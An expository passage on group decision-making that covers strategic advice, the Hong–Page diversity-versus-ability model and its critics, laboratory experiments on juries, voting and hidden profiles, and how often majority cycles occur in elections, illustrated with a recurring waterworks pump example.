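|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $13,300 | $6,700 |
| Middle | $13,300 to $46,700 | $30,000 |
| High | Above $46,700 | $73,300 |

If the pump needs $20,000, Sam would like to spend $25,000. He might want to exaggerate a little, but the only larger claim available would make Ruth spend $73,300, so he truthfully says "middle". Because Sam has a reason to exaggerate the need, a claim of great need is less believable than a claim of small need, so the high messages are vaguer.

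A smaller bias allows more detail. With a bias of $500, Sam can send ten distinguishable messages. Two intervals are possible only if 4*b* < 1. At a bias of 1/4, or $25,000, the lower interval shrinks to nothing, so at that bias or above Sam's advice conveys no information and Ruth spends $50,000 whatever he says. She may also ignore him when the bias is smaller, because if she expects his advice to be uninformative, he has no reason to make it informative.

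This leaves both of them worse off. Ruth's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $28,900 with no advice and $12,600 with the three messages. She would do better to let Sam decide than to interpret his advice, because he would overspend by exactly $5,000. Sam would also be better off if he could commit to telling the truth, since he would then miss his own target by only $5,000. Even with a bias of $25,000, when his advice is worthless, Ruth's typical error would be smaller if she let him decide than if she guessed.

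Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, identify an equilibrium in which the receiver chooses exactly what the sender would have chosen with full authority. This can happen when there are many possible actions and much is unknown. Roughly, Ruth can correct for Sam's bias when the only question is how much to spend, because she knows whether to adjust his recommendation up or down. If he recommends one repair plan out of hundreds that she does not understand, she may not know which other plan would be slightly cheaper. A biased expert's advice could therefore be most useful and most influential when the people relying on it understand the problem least.

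A biased adviser can also be credible about comparisons. Suppose two pumps have independent needs, and Sam wants to overspend on both by the same amount, so he and Ruth agree about which pump should get more. Ruth asks him only which pump needs more. She plans to spend $66,700 on the pump he names and $33,300 on the other, which are the average needs of the worse and the better pump. The total is $100,000 whatever Sam answers, so he cannot raise it by lying, and he does best to name the pump that needs more. This works however large his bias is, and it reduces Ruth's average squared error on each pump by a third.

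## The Hong–Page model of group problem-solving

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) models groups whose members agree on what makes one solution better than another but search for solutions in different ways. The members may favour different means, but they do not have the reason to mislead each other that conflicting preferences can create. Their main difficulty is finding good solutions. In a computer simulation, groups of randomly chosen members usually beat groups of the best individual performers, a result Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

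Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that a brief to the US Supreme Court used Hong and Page's result to argue for diversity in the armed forces. Hong and Page's model, however, concerns differences in thinking, and they warned that groups of mixed ethnicity, age or gender often have more conflict and poorer communication, which the model leaves out.

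### Taking turns to search

The model has a set X of possible solutions and a value function V that scores them. In Hong and Page's example, the solutions are designs for a petrol engine and V is a design's efficiency. Each agent has a way of representing the solutions, called a perspective, and a rule for which alternatives to try next, called a heuristic. Together these determine a search rule φ, where φ(*x*) is the solution the agent ends up with after starting from *x*. An agent stops at a *local optimum*, a solution at least as good as every alternative that this agent would try, but an agent with a different perspective or heuristic may still find an improvement.

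Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three agents. Suppose that the solutions are settings for the waterworks' new pump, in order of rising efficiency, and that the agents are Ruth, Sam and Tara:

| Start | Value V | Ruth ends at | Sam ends at | Tara ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
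| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Ruth reaches an average value of 0.75 on her own, while Sam and Tara each reach 0.69. Ruth is the best individual searcher, but she gets no further than b if she starts at a or b.

As a group, they take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Starting from a, Ruth moves to b, and Sam moves from there to c. Tara finds nothing better than c, and then Ruth moves to d. The search ends only at a setting that is a local optimum for all of them. Ruth's local optima are b and d, Sam's are a, c and d, and Tara's are b, c and d. Only d is on all three lists, so the group always ends there, whatever order they take turns in.

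### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation had 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent was an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent with the list (3, 8, 2) that starts at solution 1987. It checks 3 steps ahead, at 1990, and finds a lower value, so it checks 8 steps ahead, at 1995, finds a higher value and moves there. From 1995 it tries 2, 3 and 8 steps, finds nothing better and stops.

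An agent's ability was its average final value over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten agents with the highest ability with a group of ten drawn at random. In one typical run, individual scores covered a narrow range, from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 alone and scored 93.2 as a group. The random ten averaged only 85.6 alone but scored 94.7 as a group. The averages over 50 runs were:

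| Setup | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

A group of the best agents does worse than a random group because its members are too similar. On one landscape generated by Grim and colleagues, the nine best agents used only five of the twelve step lengths between them, and all nine had both 4 and 12 on their lists. Such agents tend to get stuck in the same places. The gap is smaller for groups of twenty, which have room for more variety. Allowing steps of up to 20 raises the number of possible agents to 6,840 and widens the gap.

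The result is easy to reproduce. Grim and colleagues ran 1,000 landscapes with groups of nine. Random groups scored 94.82 and groups of the best agents scored 92.53, with the random group ahead 97.6 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how far it applies.

### Randomness, coverage and expertise

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), also reproduced the simulation but attributed the result to randomness. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) counted as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Groups that Thompson chose for the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median random group. She added that one could call the same measure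 "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

Grim and colleagues replied that the useful kind of diversity is *coverage*, the number of different step lengths in the group. Groups they built to maximize coverage clearly beat random groups. Daniel Singer, a coauthor, defended the same conclusion in his 2019 paper *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. The lists that Thompson printed from one of her own runs fit this explanation. Her ten best agents have 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, while her ten random agents have 19.

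But high coverage also makes the random group's success less impressive. With steps of up to 12, the chance that none of ten random agents has a particular step length is (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6 percent. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of such groups had all twelve step lengths, and only 13 percent lacked more than two. A group like this can try almost every step that anyone in the model can take, so a group of more skilled agents can hardly outperform it when trying another step carries no penalty.

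The model also leaves very little room for skill. Neighbouring points have unrelated values, so an agent that does well on one landscape does no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling the best agents lucky. Expertise should carry over to similar problems, so an expert on fuel efficiency ought to judge next year's cars about as well as this year's.

One version of the model represents expertise with smoother landscapes. Only some of the points get random heights, and straight lines connect them. The smoothing factor is the average distance between these points. An agent can climb a slope in steps of 1 and jump over a valley with a step of 12, and the same agents tended to do well on different landscapes. Above a smoothing factor of 4, groups of the best agents scored slightly higher than random groups. At a factor of 6, the best agents scored 0.760 and the random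 groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other changes favoured random groups again. At a smoothing factor of 8, they regained the lead when steps could be as long as 24. They also gained when all members searched simultaneously and the group adopted the best solution found, although Hong and Page had reported that this made no apparent difference. In many respects, groups that mixed top performers with random agents did better than groups made up of only one kind.

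Reijula and Kuorikoski tested a different kind of landscape, containing a rising "stairway" that agents could climb if they had the right steps. Groups of the best agents usually did better than groups of random agents, especially when the groups were small and the stairways simple. Random groups had a slight advantage when both the group and the number of steps needed were large. The simulations support the claim that a varied group can, but does not always, beat a group of top performers. Anyone choosing an actual team would need to know what sort of problem it faces and how its members will work together.

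### The theorem

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It makes these assumptions about a finite set of solutions and a finite pool of agents:

- All agents use the same V, which has a single highest point *x*\*.
- No agent ever moves to a worse solution, and an agent who has stopped gains nothing by searching again.
- No agent finds *x*\* from every starting point.
- For every solution other than *x*\*, at least one agent moves away from it.
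- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers *N₁* and *N* such that *N₁* agents drawn at random do better together than the best *N₁* out of *N* agents drawn at random. A draw can include the same agent more than once.

Thompson explains the proof with a die whose faces stand for the six agents in a pool, of whom agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws select the first group at random. It includes all six agents with a probability of about 99.9 percent, and all six together always reach *x*\*. The second group is the best fifty agents from 10,000 throws, and these will almost certainly all be copies of agent 1. The second copy starts where the first one stopped and gets no further, so fifty copies do no better than one. Agent 1 sometimes fails to find *x*\*, so the random group does better.

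For a pool of any size, let *m* be the probability of drawing the agent who is least likely to come up. Each solution other than *x*\* has at least one agent who would move away from it, and the chance that *N₁* draws all miss that agent is at most (1 − *m*)^*N₁*. If |X| is the number of solutions, the chance that the random group can get stuck anywhere short of *x*\* is at most

(|X| − 1) × (1 − *m*)^*N₁*,

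which shrinks to zero as *N₁* grows.

Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than repeat its assumptions. It compares a group that contains everybody with a group that in effect contains one person. Hong and Page introduced their question with an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the twenty ranked just below the top scorer or twenty at random. To apply the theorem, the employer would need unlimited clones of each applicant. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Hong and Page had said that the identical agents are an artefact of the finite version of the theorem, and that in a more general version the best agents are merely similar. Romaniega replies that the general version assumes this similarity.

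Thompson also found a mistake. If solutions b and c have equal values, some agents may move from b to c and others from c to b. Someone is then always willing to move, as the fourth assumption requires, but the group may never find the better solution d. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, although he valued her discussion of randomization. He thought a simple tie-breaking rule would solve this problem. Romaniega objects that such a rule can settle the choice between b and c but gives no one a way to reach d. The problem is solved by assuming either that no two solutions have the same value or that, for every solution short of the best, someone can find a strictly better one.

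The mistake is therefore easy to fix, and Kuehn is right that the theorem survives. But the fix makes Thompson's complaint about the theorem's content harder to answer, because if every solution except the best has some agent who can improve it, a group that includes every agent will obviously reach the best one. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof and describe the result as a weak existence claim about large numbers of agents. A manager can't use the result to work out how much ability to give up for more variety in a team of ten.

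The theorem does not explain the simulation very well either. Thompson points out that all the agents get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point is within one step of it. With 2,000 points and steps of up to 20, the chance that the highest point is that close is about 1 percent, so the simulation almost always violates the theorem's fourth assumption.

### When one member wants something else

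Everything so far depends on the shared function V, which Romaniega lists as his Assumption 1. Suppose setting d is the most efficient but also the noisiest, and Sam, who has to answer the noise complaints, ranks c above d. Sam's values are now 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b, 1 for c and 3/4 for d. His search rule changes only at d, from which he now moves to c.

From a, the search begins as before. Ruth moves to b, Sam to c and Ruth to d. Sam then moves back to c, Ruth returns to d, and they alternate between the two for ever. Ruth's local optima are b and d, while Sam's are now a and c, so no setting is a local optimum for both. Neither is making a mistake, and more searching won't end the cycle.

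The group therefore has to decide whose agreement a change needs. Two obvious possibilities are to require that nobody thinks the change makes things worse, or that a majority prefers it:

| Rule | End point from a, b or c | End point from d | Average value to Ruth and Tara | Average value to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may make a change | None: c and d alternate | None: c and d alternate | – | – |
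| Unanimous consent | c | d | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Majority consent | d | d | 1 | 0.75 |

Under unanimous consent, all three do better by their own standards than they would by searching alone, which would give Ruth 0.75, Tara 0.69 and Sam 0.81. The benefit of searching in different ways can therefore persist despite some disagreement about the goal, here because all three still agree that b is better than a and that c is better than b. But the outcome now depends on where the group starts, because once it is at either c or d, someone will veto the move to the other. Ruth would therefore like to begin at d, and Sam would like to begin anywhere else.

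Majority consent takes the group to d from every starting point, against Sam's wishes, and on average he does worse than he would by searching alone. Majority consent may also fail to produce a final choice if the three agents' rankings of b, c and d form a majority cycle.

A member who expects to lose a later vote may also keep a good idea to himself. Suppose Sam dislikes the noise enough to rank d below b, which makes his ordering c, b, d, a. The group has reached b, and only Sam has thought of c. If he mentions it, everyone will agree to it, but Ruth will then propose d and win the vote. If Sam foresees this, he will say nothing, and the group will stay at b although all three prefer c. A veto would make it safe for him to speak. Hong and Page's agents don't face this problem because they look only one move ahead, as Holman and colleagues note. Even if they looked further, their shared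 V would give them no reason to hide an improvement.

The Hong–Page model needs an aggregation rule when the group's members do not share an ordering of outcomes. The choice of rule affects both what members are willing to contribute and which solution the group reaches.

### A rival theorem

Romaniega builds a version of the model in which the agents can disagree, though he does not change their values in this way. If one agent proposes a change and the next agent reverses it, the discussion ends and the group keeps the solution it had before the proposal. In the pump example, this rule gives the same results as unanimous consent. Starting from a, the group stops at c when Sam reverses Ruth's move to d.

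Romaniega then compares two groups, with the next speaker always chosen at random. In the "ability" group, nobody ever makes a solution worse, and all members know the answer in some set of cases. In every other case, exactly one member can find an improvement. The "diversity" group has many more ideas. From every solution except *x*\* and one other, its members can between them reach every better solution. At that other solution, one member makes a change for the worse. The ability group reaches *x*\* with probability one, while the diversity group has some chance of reaching a deadlock first and so does worse on average. He calls this result "Ability Trumps Diversity".

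One could object that he puts the only mistake in the diverse group, so his conclusion follows from his assumptions about as directly as Hong and Page's follows from theirs. He more or less agrees, and does not claim that anything about society follows from his theorem. He uses it to show how easily different assumptions reverse the slogan. The theorem also doesn't show that the loss is large, since one mistake at one solution might hardly matter.

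In Romaniega's theorem, all the agents still share V, so an agent who lowers it must be wrong. Sam's move from d to c also lowers V, but he is as good as ever at finding what he wants. Someone who judged the waterworks only by its efficiency would wrongly record him as having become less able.

### Applying the model to politics

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the model to defend democracy. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can say in advance whose way of thinking it will need. The cheapest way to get enough variety is to include everybody. Landemore and Page have each set out the conditions under which they expect the result to hold:

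- The problem is hard enough that no individual always solves it.
- The participants are all reasonably smart.
- They think differently enough that only the best solution is a local optimum for all of them.
- The group has more than a handful of members and comes from a large population.

Landemore describes these conditions as "not utterly demanding". None of them explicitly requires citizens to want the same thing, but the third requires it in effect. As she explains it, the best solution must be obvious to all the participants once they are made to think of it. That cannot be true of Ruth and Sam, who both know all about c and d.

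Romaniega complains that this list leaves out several assumptions, including the one about clones. He also sees a contradiction, because the model's discussions always end in unanimous agreement, while Landemore writes that real deliberation rarely does and denies that she has to assume disagreement away. Her account may partly answer this objection, since she describes democracy as deliberation followed by a majority vote, which supplies an aggregation rule that the Hong–Page model lacks. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to trust that vote if people still have different beliefs about what will work after the discussion, but if they have different aims, the vote may produce a cycle or overrule the minority. Landemore defines cognitive diversity as the use of different models of how the world works, so her argument seems to be mainly about differences in belief.

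Many political philosophers think that differences in aims are permanent. John Rawls held that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about what makes a good life, which he called reasonable pluralism. Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2010) that they will also disagree about justice, and that we should not expect them to settle on the same proposal. Romaniega translates both views into the terms of the model and finds that neither satisfies Assumption 1. He reads Rawls as saying that citizens have different value functions with the same highest point, and Gaus as saying that they do not share even the highest point.

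Even the milder kind of disagreement can stop the search. Suppose everybody at the waterworks ranks d first, but Sam now ranks b above c. Only he thinks of moving from b to c, and he no longer wants to. Ruth would accept c and could get from there to d, but c doesn't occur to her. Starting from a, the group gets stuck at b although all three agree that d is best. Sam would suggest c if he knew it led to d, but the agents in the model do not plan that far ahead.

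This objection limits the model's scope but does not show that the model is wrong about questions on which people share a standard, such as how to mend a given list of roads for the least money. Where people's values differ, the model could still describe the discussion up to the point where no change remains that everyone would prefer. How much of politics takes place before that point is an empirical question that neither Landemore's argument nor Romaniega's settles.

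### Averaging guesses and averaging wishes

Page and Landemore also rely on a second result, the *diversity prediction theorem*, which is about estimating a number. Let *sᵢ* be member *i*'s estimate, *c* the average estimate and θ the true value. Then

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*sᵢ* − θ)² − average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)².

The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which Hong and Page call predictive diversity. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tara guess that a pump will last another 14, 22 and 27 weeks, and it lasts 20. Their average guess is 21, so the group's squared error is 1. This equals the members' average squared error, 29.7, minus the variance of their guesses, 28.7.

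Landemore concludes that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error by as much as an extra unit of individual ability. Romaniega points out that changing either quantity usually changes the other. If Tara guesses 42 weeks instead of 27, the variance rises from 28.7 to 138.7, but the group's squared error rises from 1 to 36 because her guess is so much worse. Page makes a similar point in *The Diversity Bonus*, writing that it makes little sense to pick the people whose predictions differ most.

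The theorem also requires a single true value θ that all the estimates are aiming at. Suppose instead that 14, 22 and 27 are the numbers of weeks that the three agents would *like* to leave between inspections, because they care to different degrees about cost and safety. No true value exists for the average to approach. If the group chooses an interval of *y* weeks, and we measure each member's dissatisfaction by the squared distance from their favourite, then

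average dissatisfaction = average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)² + (*c* − *y*)².

This is the same equation as before, rearranged and with *y* in place of θ. Average dissatisfaction is lowest when the group chooses the average, 21 weeks, but it is still 28.7. This minimum comes from the variety among members' wishes, whereas variety among their guesses makes the group more accurate for a given level of individual error.

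## Laboratory experiments with people

Records of real committees seldom show whether members disagreed about the facts or about what they wanted. In a laboratory, the experimenter can control what members want by paying them according to the group's choice. Members have a common aim if they all earn a dollar when the group picks the right option, but a member who earns a dollar whenever the group picks X, right or wrong, is a partisan. The experimenter also knows which option is right and can compare each vote with the signal that member received.

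### Juries that want the same verdict

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, asked groups of three or six people to work out which of two jars they faced, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Each member privately saw the colour of one ball, which indicated the right jar 70 percent of the time. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed a unanimous vote. Everyone wanted the group to name the right jar.

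The experiment tested a prediction that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had published in 1998. Under unanimity, one juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and that is itself evidence of guilt. A juror whose own signal points to innocence should therefore vote to convict with some probability σ. If jurors with a guilty signal always convict, σ is the value that leaves the others indifferent:

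0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3σ)^(*n*−1) = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7σ)^(*n*−1).

This gives σ = 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six. The error rates that follow are:

| Jurors and rule | How they vote | Convicts the innocent | Acquits the guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | By their signals | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Three, unanimity | By their signals | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Three, unanimity | In equilibrium | 14.1% | 49.9% |
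| Six, four votes needed | By their signals | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| Six, unanimity | By their signals | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| Six, unanimity | In equilibrium | 18.6% | 48.5% |

For six jurors, unanimity should convict more innocent people than majority rule does, although people usually defend it as a protection for the innocent.

Many subjects voted strategically. Under unanimity, those with an innocent signal voted to convict a little over a third of the time in groups of three, close to the prediction, and a little under half the time in groups of six, well below it. But Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory.

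These two findings conflict less than they appear to. If members of a six-person jury who receive innocent signals vote to convict only half the time, the jury convicts an innocent defendant in 7.5 percent of cases instead of 18.6, but it also acquits 62 percent of guilty defendants. A single careless vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so random mistakes lower the rate of wrongful convictions further.

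Some groups also took a non-binding straw poll before they voted, and most subjects reported their signals honestly. The political scientist Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that voters with a common aim have no reason to lie in such a poll.

### Voters who face partisans

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, varied how many partisans the other voters faced. Its groups had fewer than ten voters, and theory makes definite predictions even at that size.

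Suppose seven independents want to choose whichever of A and B is right, and each option is equally likely to be right. Each independent has a one-in-four chance of learning the answer, and the rest learn nothing. If there are no partisans, the uninformed should abstain. The group then has to guess only when nobody knows the answer, and it is right 93 percent of the time. Now add two partisans who always vote for A. If the uninformed still abstain, A wins whenever it is right, but when B is right, it wins outright only if at least three of the seven know the answer. The group's accuracy falls to 70 percent. In equilibrium, each uninformed independent votes for B about a third of the time with two partisans, and about three quarters of the time with four.

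| How often the uninformed vote for B, with two partisans for A | Right if A is right | Right if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| One time in six | 96% | 67% | 81% |
| One time in three | 85% | 86% | 85% |

The people in the experiment behaved as if they understood this. They adjusted their votes to partly offset the partisans, some more than others. Turnout, winning margins and efficiency (roughly, how much of the attainable payoff the voters earned) still stayed close to the predictions. Incomplete adjustment may not hurt much because, as the middle row of the table shows, voters who make only half the required correction get about three quarters of the benefit of the full correction.

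So people can work around a known bias in the vote without talking to one another. But the theory assumes that they know how many partisans there are and which side the partisans favour, and members of a real committee may not know this.

### Adding free discussion

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups vote by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. They varied the members' interests from common to conflicting, and let only some groups talk before voting. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion made the rules matter much less and improved efficiency throughout.

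For groups with a common aim, this is what one would expect. Take nine members with signals that are right 70 percent of the time, and suppose that option Y wins unless X gets the required number of votes:

| Votes X needs | Right if members vote by their own signals | Right if they first share all signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 of 9 | 85% | 90% |
| 9 of 9 | 52% | 90% |

After the members count their signals, all nine want the option that more signals support and vote for it, so it meets any threshold. Strategic voting without discussion would raise the figure in the last row only to 66 percent.

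Conflicting interests make the improvement more surprising. Suppose four of the nine are partisans for X who report signals favouring X whatever they saw. If the other five believe them and add up all nine reports, the five back the right option only 58 percent of the time. If the five know who the partisans are and ignore them, they are right 84 percent of the time. They can reach 90 percent only if the partisans tell the truth, which the partisans have no selfish reason to do.

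Yet people in the experiment consistently revealed what they had seen in their messages, and the messages predicted the groups' decisions well. Goeree and Yariv also found that people addressed their messages to the whole group. Discussion therefore preserved much of the information that a group with conflicting preferences would be expected to lose.

Even a discussion in which everyone shares their signals fully and honestly will not get Y chosen if the four partisans care only about X and the rule lets any one of them block Y. Most of the group could then get the wrong option by their own standards, although everyone had told the truth.

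The benefit also depends on the cost of communication. When a later experiment made communication costly, the differences between voting rules returned, because members kept talking often only when the group had to reach a consensus. Adding an expert to the group increased communication but did not necessarily make the outcome more efficient.

### Why people reveal so much

Crawford and Sobel's model of strategic advice predicts that a biased sender will send vague messages and that a very biased one will send messages with no useful information. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested the model directly in 2006. Senders revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. People therefore seem to be more honest than the theory predicts in pairs as well as in groups.

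One likely reason is that a lie in a group seldom changes the decision. Suppose eight honest members and one partisan for X pool their signals, and the partisan saw a Y signal. Reporting X changes the decision only if the other eight split evenly, which happens 13.6 percent of the time. If the partisan earns $1 when the group chooses X, the lie is worth less than 14 cents on average, and even a mild dislike of lying could outweigh that. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver has no other source of information, so any exaggeration the receiver believes changes the decision.

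Partisans may also care a little about everyone else's earnings. When the lie works, Y is 70 percent likely to be right, so switching the group to X gives the partisan $1 but costs each of the other eight an expected 40 cents, or $3.20 in all. A partisan who valued another person's dollar at a third of his own would tell the truth.

Limited foresight could produce the same behaviour. Somebody who has not thought about how listeners will interpret a message may just report what they saw, and listeners who expect this will believe it. Cai and Wang thought their data fitted a model of this kind, in which people reason only a few steps ahead.

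These explanations imply different behavior outside the laboratory. If people tell the truth because lying gains them only 14 cents, they may lie when the gain is a factory or a ministry. If they have not worked out how to exploit their listeners, they will learn from practice and professional advisers. A real aversion to lying would probably last longer, though people who avoid lying can still mislead one another by leaving things out.

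### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied omission for longer than economists have, using the *hidden profile* task. "Profile" here means a description of the options, not a list of orderings. Experimenters divide the evidence among group members so that the facts everyone knows favour an inferior option, and the group can identify the best one only by combining facts known to only one member each.

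Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. Groups of four students chose one of three fictional candidates for student body president. One candidate had the most good qualities overall. In some groups, every member read the complete descriptions, and more than four fifths of these groups chose that candidate. In the other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, though together the four members had the full list. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Discussion tended to stay with facts everyone already had and to support the preferences members came in with.

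Later studies found much the same. In 2012 the communication researchers Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 of them, covering 3,189 groups, and reported that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information.

Group members can neglect facts that only one of them knows even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose that each of three members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 40 percent of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). Stasser and Titus proposed a sampling model of this form in 1987. It implies that even a group with a common aim will spend too much of its time on facts that everyone already knows.

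Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, suspected that motives matter too. They pointed out that researchers had assumed their subjects were cooperating, although people in a discussion may also want to look clever, gain status or take credit. Earlier work had found that members who already had high status mentioned more of the facts only they knew. To isolate the effect of motives, Toma and Butera gave all the groups the same evidence, but gave some cooperative instructions and others competitive ones.

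The subjects were 90 psychology students at a French university, in 30 groups of three. Half the groups were cooperative and half were competitive. Each group investigated a road accident with four suspects: Mr. X, Mrs. Y, Mr. Z and Mr. X's son. Of the 28 clues, 19 were given to all three members, and each member also had three that the others didn't. Together, the nine private clues cleared the first three suspects and incriminated the son, whom only one of the shared clues mentioned.

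The clues also led each member towards a different wrong suspect, but let that member correct somebody else. For example, the person who suspected Mr. X had a clue that the guilty party was a man, which cleared Mrs. Y. Members could therefore choose whether to correct a colleague's error.

These participants, unlike the students in most earlier studies, knew which of their clues were private, so they could withhold them on purpose. In an earlier check with 66 other students, 46 correctly picked out all their private clues. Another 31 students, who saw all the clues, rated the private ones more important than the others, at 6.9 against 5.5 on a nine-point scale.

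Competing groups withheld more of their private clues than cooperating groups did, while the difference for shared clues was not statistically significant. This suggests that competitors withheld clues strategically, because a general reluctance to talk would have affected both kinds of clue. Competitors were also less willing to give up their first suspicions, and they reached worse decisions.

In the statistical analysis, this reluctance to change their minds, rather than withholding information, accounted for the groups' worse decisions. A second experiment repeated the findings and linked the behaviour to mistrust. Earlier research by Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt also supports this explanation. People in their studies often failed to find the right answer even when they had all the information, because they would not abandon their initial preferences. Making members disclose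 everything may therefore improve decisions less than one would hope. However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that competition does harm. Toma and Butera assigned competition at random, but they only observed how readily people changed their minds, and they had just 15 groups in each condition.

The same two psychologists go further in their 2015 review, *Cooperation versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision Making*, and propose treating the sharing and use of information in groups as strategic behaviour. This seems right for competitive groups. It is harder to assess as a general account of hidden profiles, because the sampling model also predicts that cooperative groups will neglect private facts, and researchers cannot tell from a low rate of mention alone whether people forgot a fact or concealed it.

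Other experiments fit the view that motives matter. Wolfgang Steinel and colleagues reported in 2010 that whether people reveal information, conceal it or lie about it depends on their social motivation, how important the information is and who else has it. Telling a group which member is the expert on each topic helps cooperative members pool their knowledge, but experts with competitive goals tend to withhold theirs.

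The competitors in the accident study had a different conflict from the partisans in the voting experiments. They disagreed about who should benefit from the investigation. Nobody gained simply from blaming Mrs. Y, and all three group members could have agreed on the culprit if they had seen the whole file. If "we solve it and I get the credit" and "we solve it and you get the credit" are two different outcomes, competitors rank them differently even though they share a standard for judging the answer. A group can thus lose the benefits of a common ordering even when its members don't disagree about the decision itself.

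### Preferences that come from a payment

Paying subjects to prefer an outcome works only if they care more about the money than about anything else in the experiment. Economists' subjects usually earn cents or a few dollars from a single decision, and Toma and Butera's students took part for course credit. At these stakes, a wish to be honest, to be fair or to please the experimenter can easily outweigh the preference the payment was meant to create.

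This matters most for the finding that discussion works even when interests conflict. If a participant paid to want X privately prefers that the whole group do well, the experimenter will record a partisan who told the truth, when that person largely shared the group's aim. The result would then be weaker evidence about groups in conflict than it appears. Repeating such experiments with much larger payments would help, as would using people who already disagree about something they care about, such as a tax or a planning decision. People also find such convictions harder to put aside at the end of the session than a payment schedule.

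If experimenters used people's existing convictions, however, they would have no known correct answer to compare with the group's decision. Researchers can report error rates for juries because they know which jar they used, and they can count concealed clues because they wrote them. When members want different things, researchers can still compare the money the group earned with the most it could have earned. But that comparison counts a dollar as equal no matter who receives it, and a committee dividing a real budget would have to agree to that assumption before making the same comparison.

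## Election records and deliberative polls

Ballots and opinion surveys record preferences that were not induced by payment. They can therefore help show how often real groups have preference profiles that produce a majority cycle, a question Arrow's theorem leaves open.

### What chance alone would produce

The usual baseline assumes that every voter is equally likely to hold any strict ordering, independently of the others. The chance of a cycle among three options then rises from 5.6 percent with three voters to 8.7 percent with 101, and approaches 8.8 percent as the electorate grows.

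We can work out this limit from the three majority contests: A against B, B against C, and C against A. If each were a separate coin toss, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, which is 25 percent. But a voter who prefers A to B also prefers B to C only a third of the time, because no voter has a cyclic ordering. The margins in any two of these contests therefore have a correlation of −1/3. In a large electorate the margins follow a normal distribution, and the probability of a cycle is

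1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

The more options there are, the more likely it is that none beats all the others. With 25 voters, the chance of this rises from about 8 percent for three options to 48 percent for ten.

The baseline is artificial because it assumes that every pair of options is exactly tied in the wider population, so that chance decides each majority. If 51 percent of people instead prefer A to B, a random group of 101 will still have a majority for B 42 percent of the time, but a group of 10,001 will have one only 2 percent of the time. A large electorate therefore reproduces the population's majorities. Cycles almost disappear if those majorities form an ordering, but a cycle is almost certain if a third of the population holds each of the three waterworks orderings. For this reason, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues model distributions of preferences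 on surveys instead of assuming them.

### Counting cycles

Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed several decades of studies covering 265 elections, of which 25 (9.4 percent) had a cycle. This rate is very close to the baseline, but probably by coincidence, since the elections varied greatly in size and researchers are more likely to write about a cycle than about its absence. Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled.

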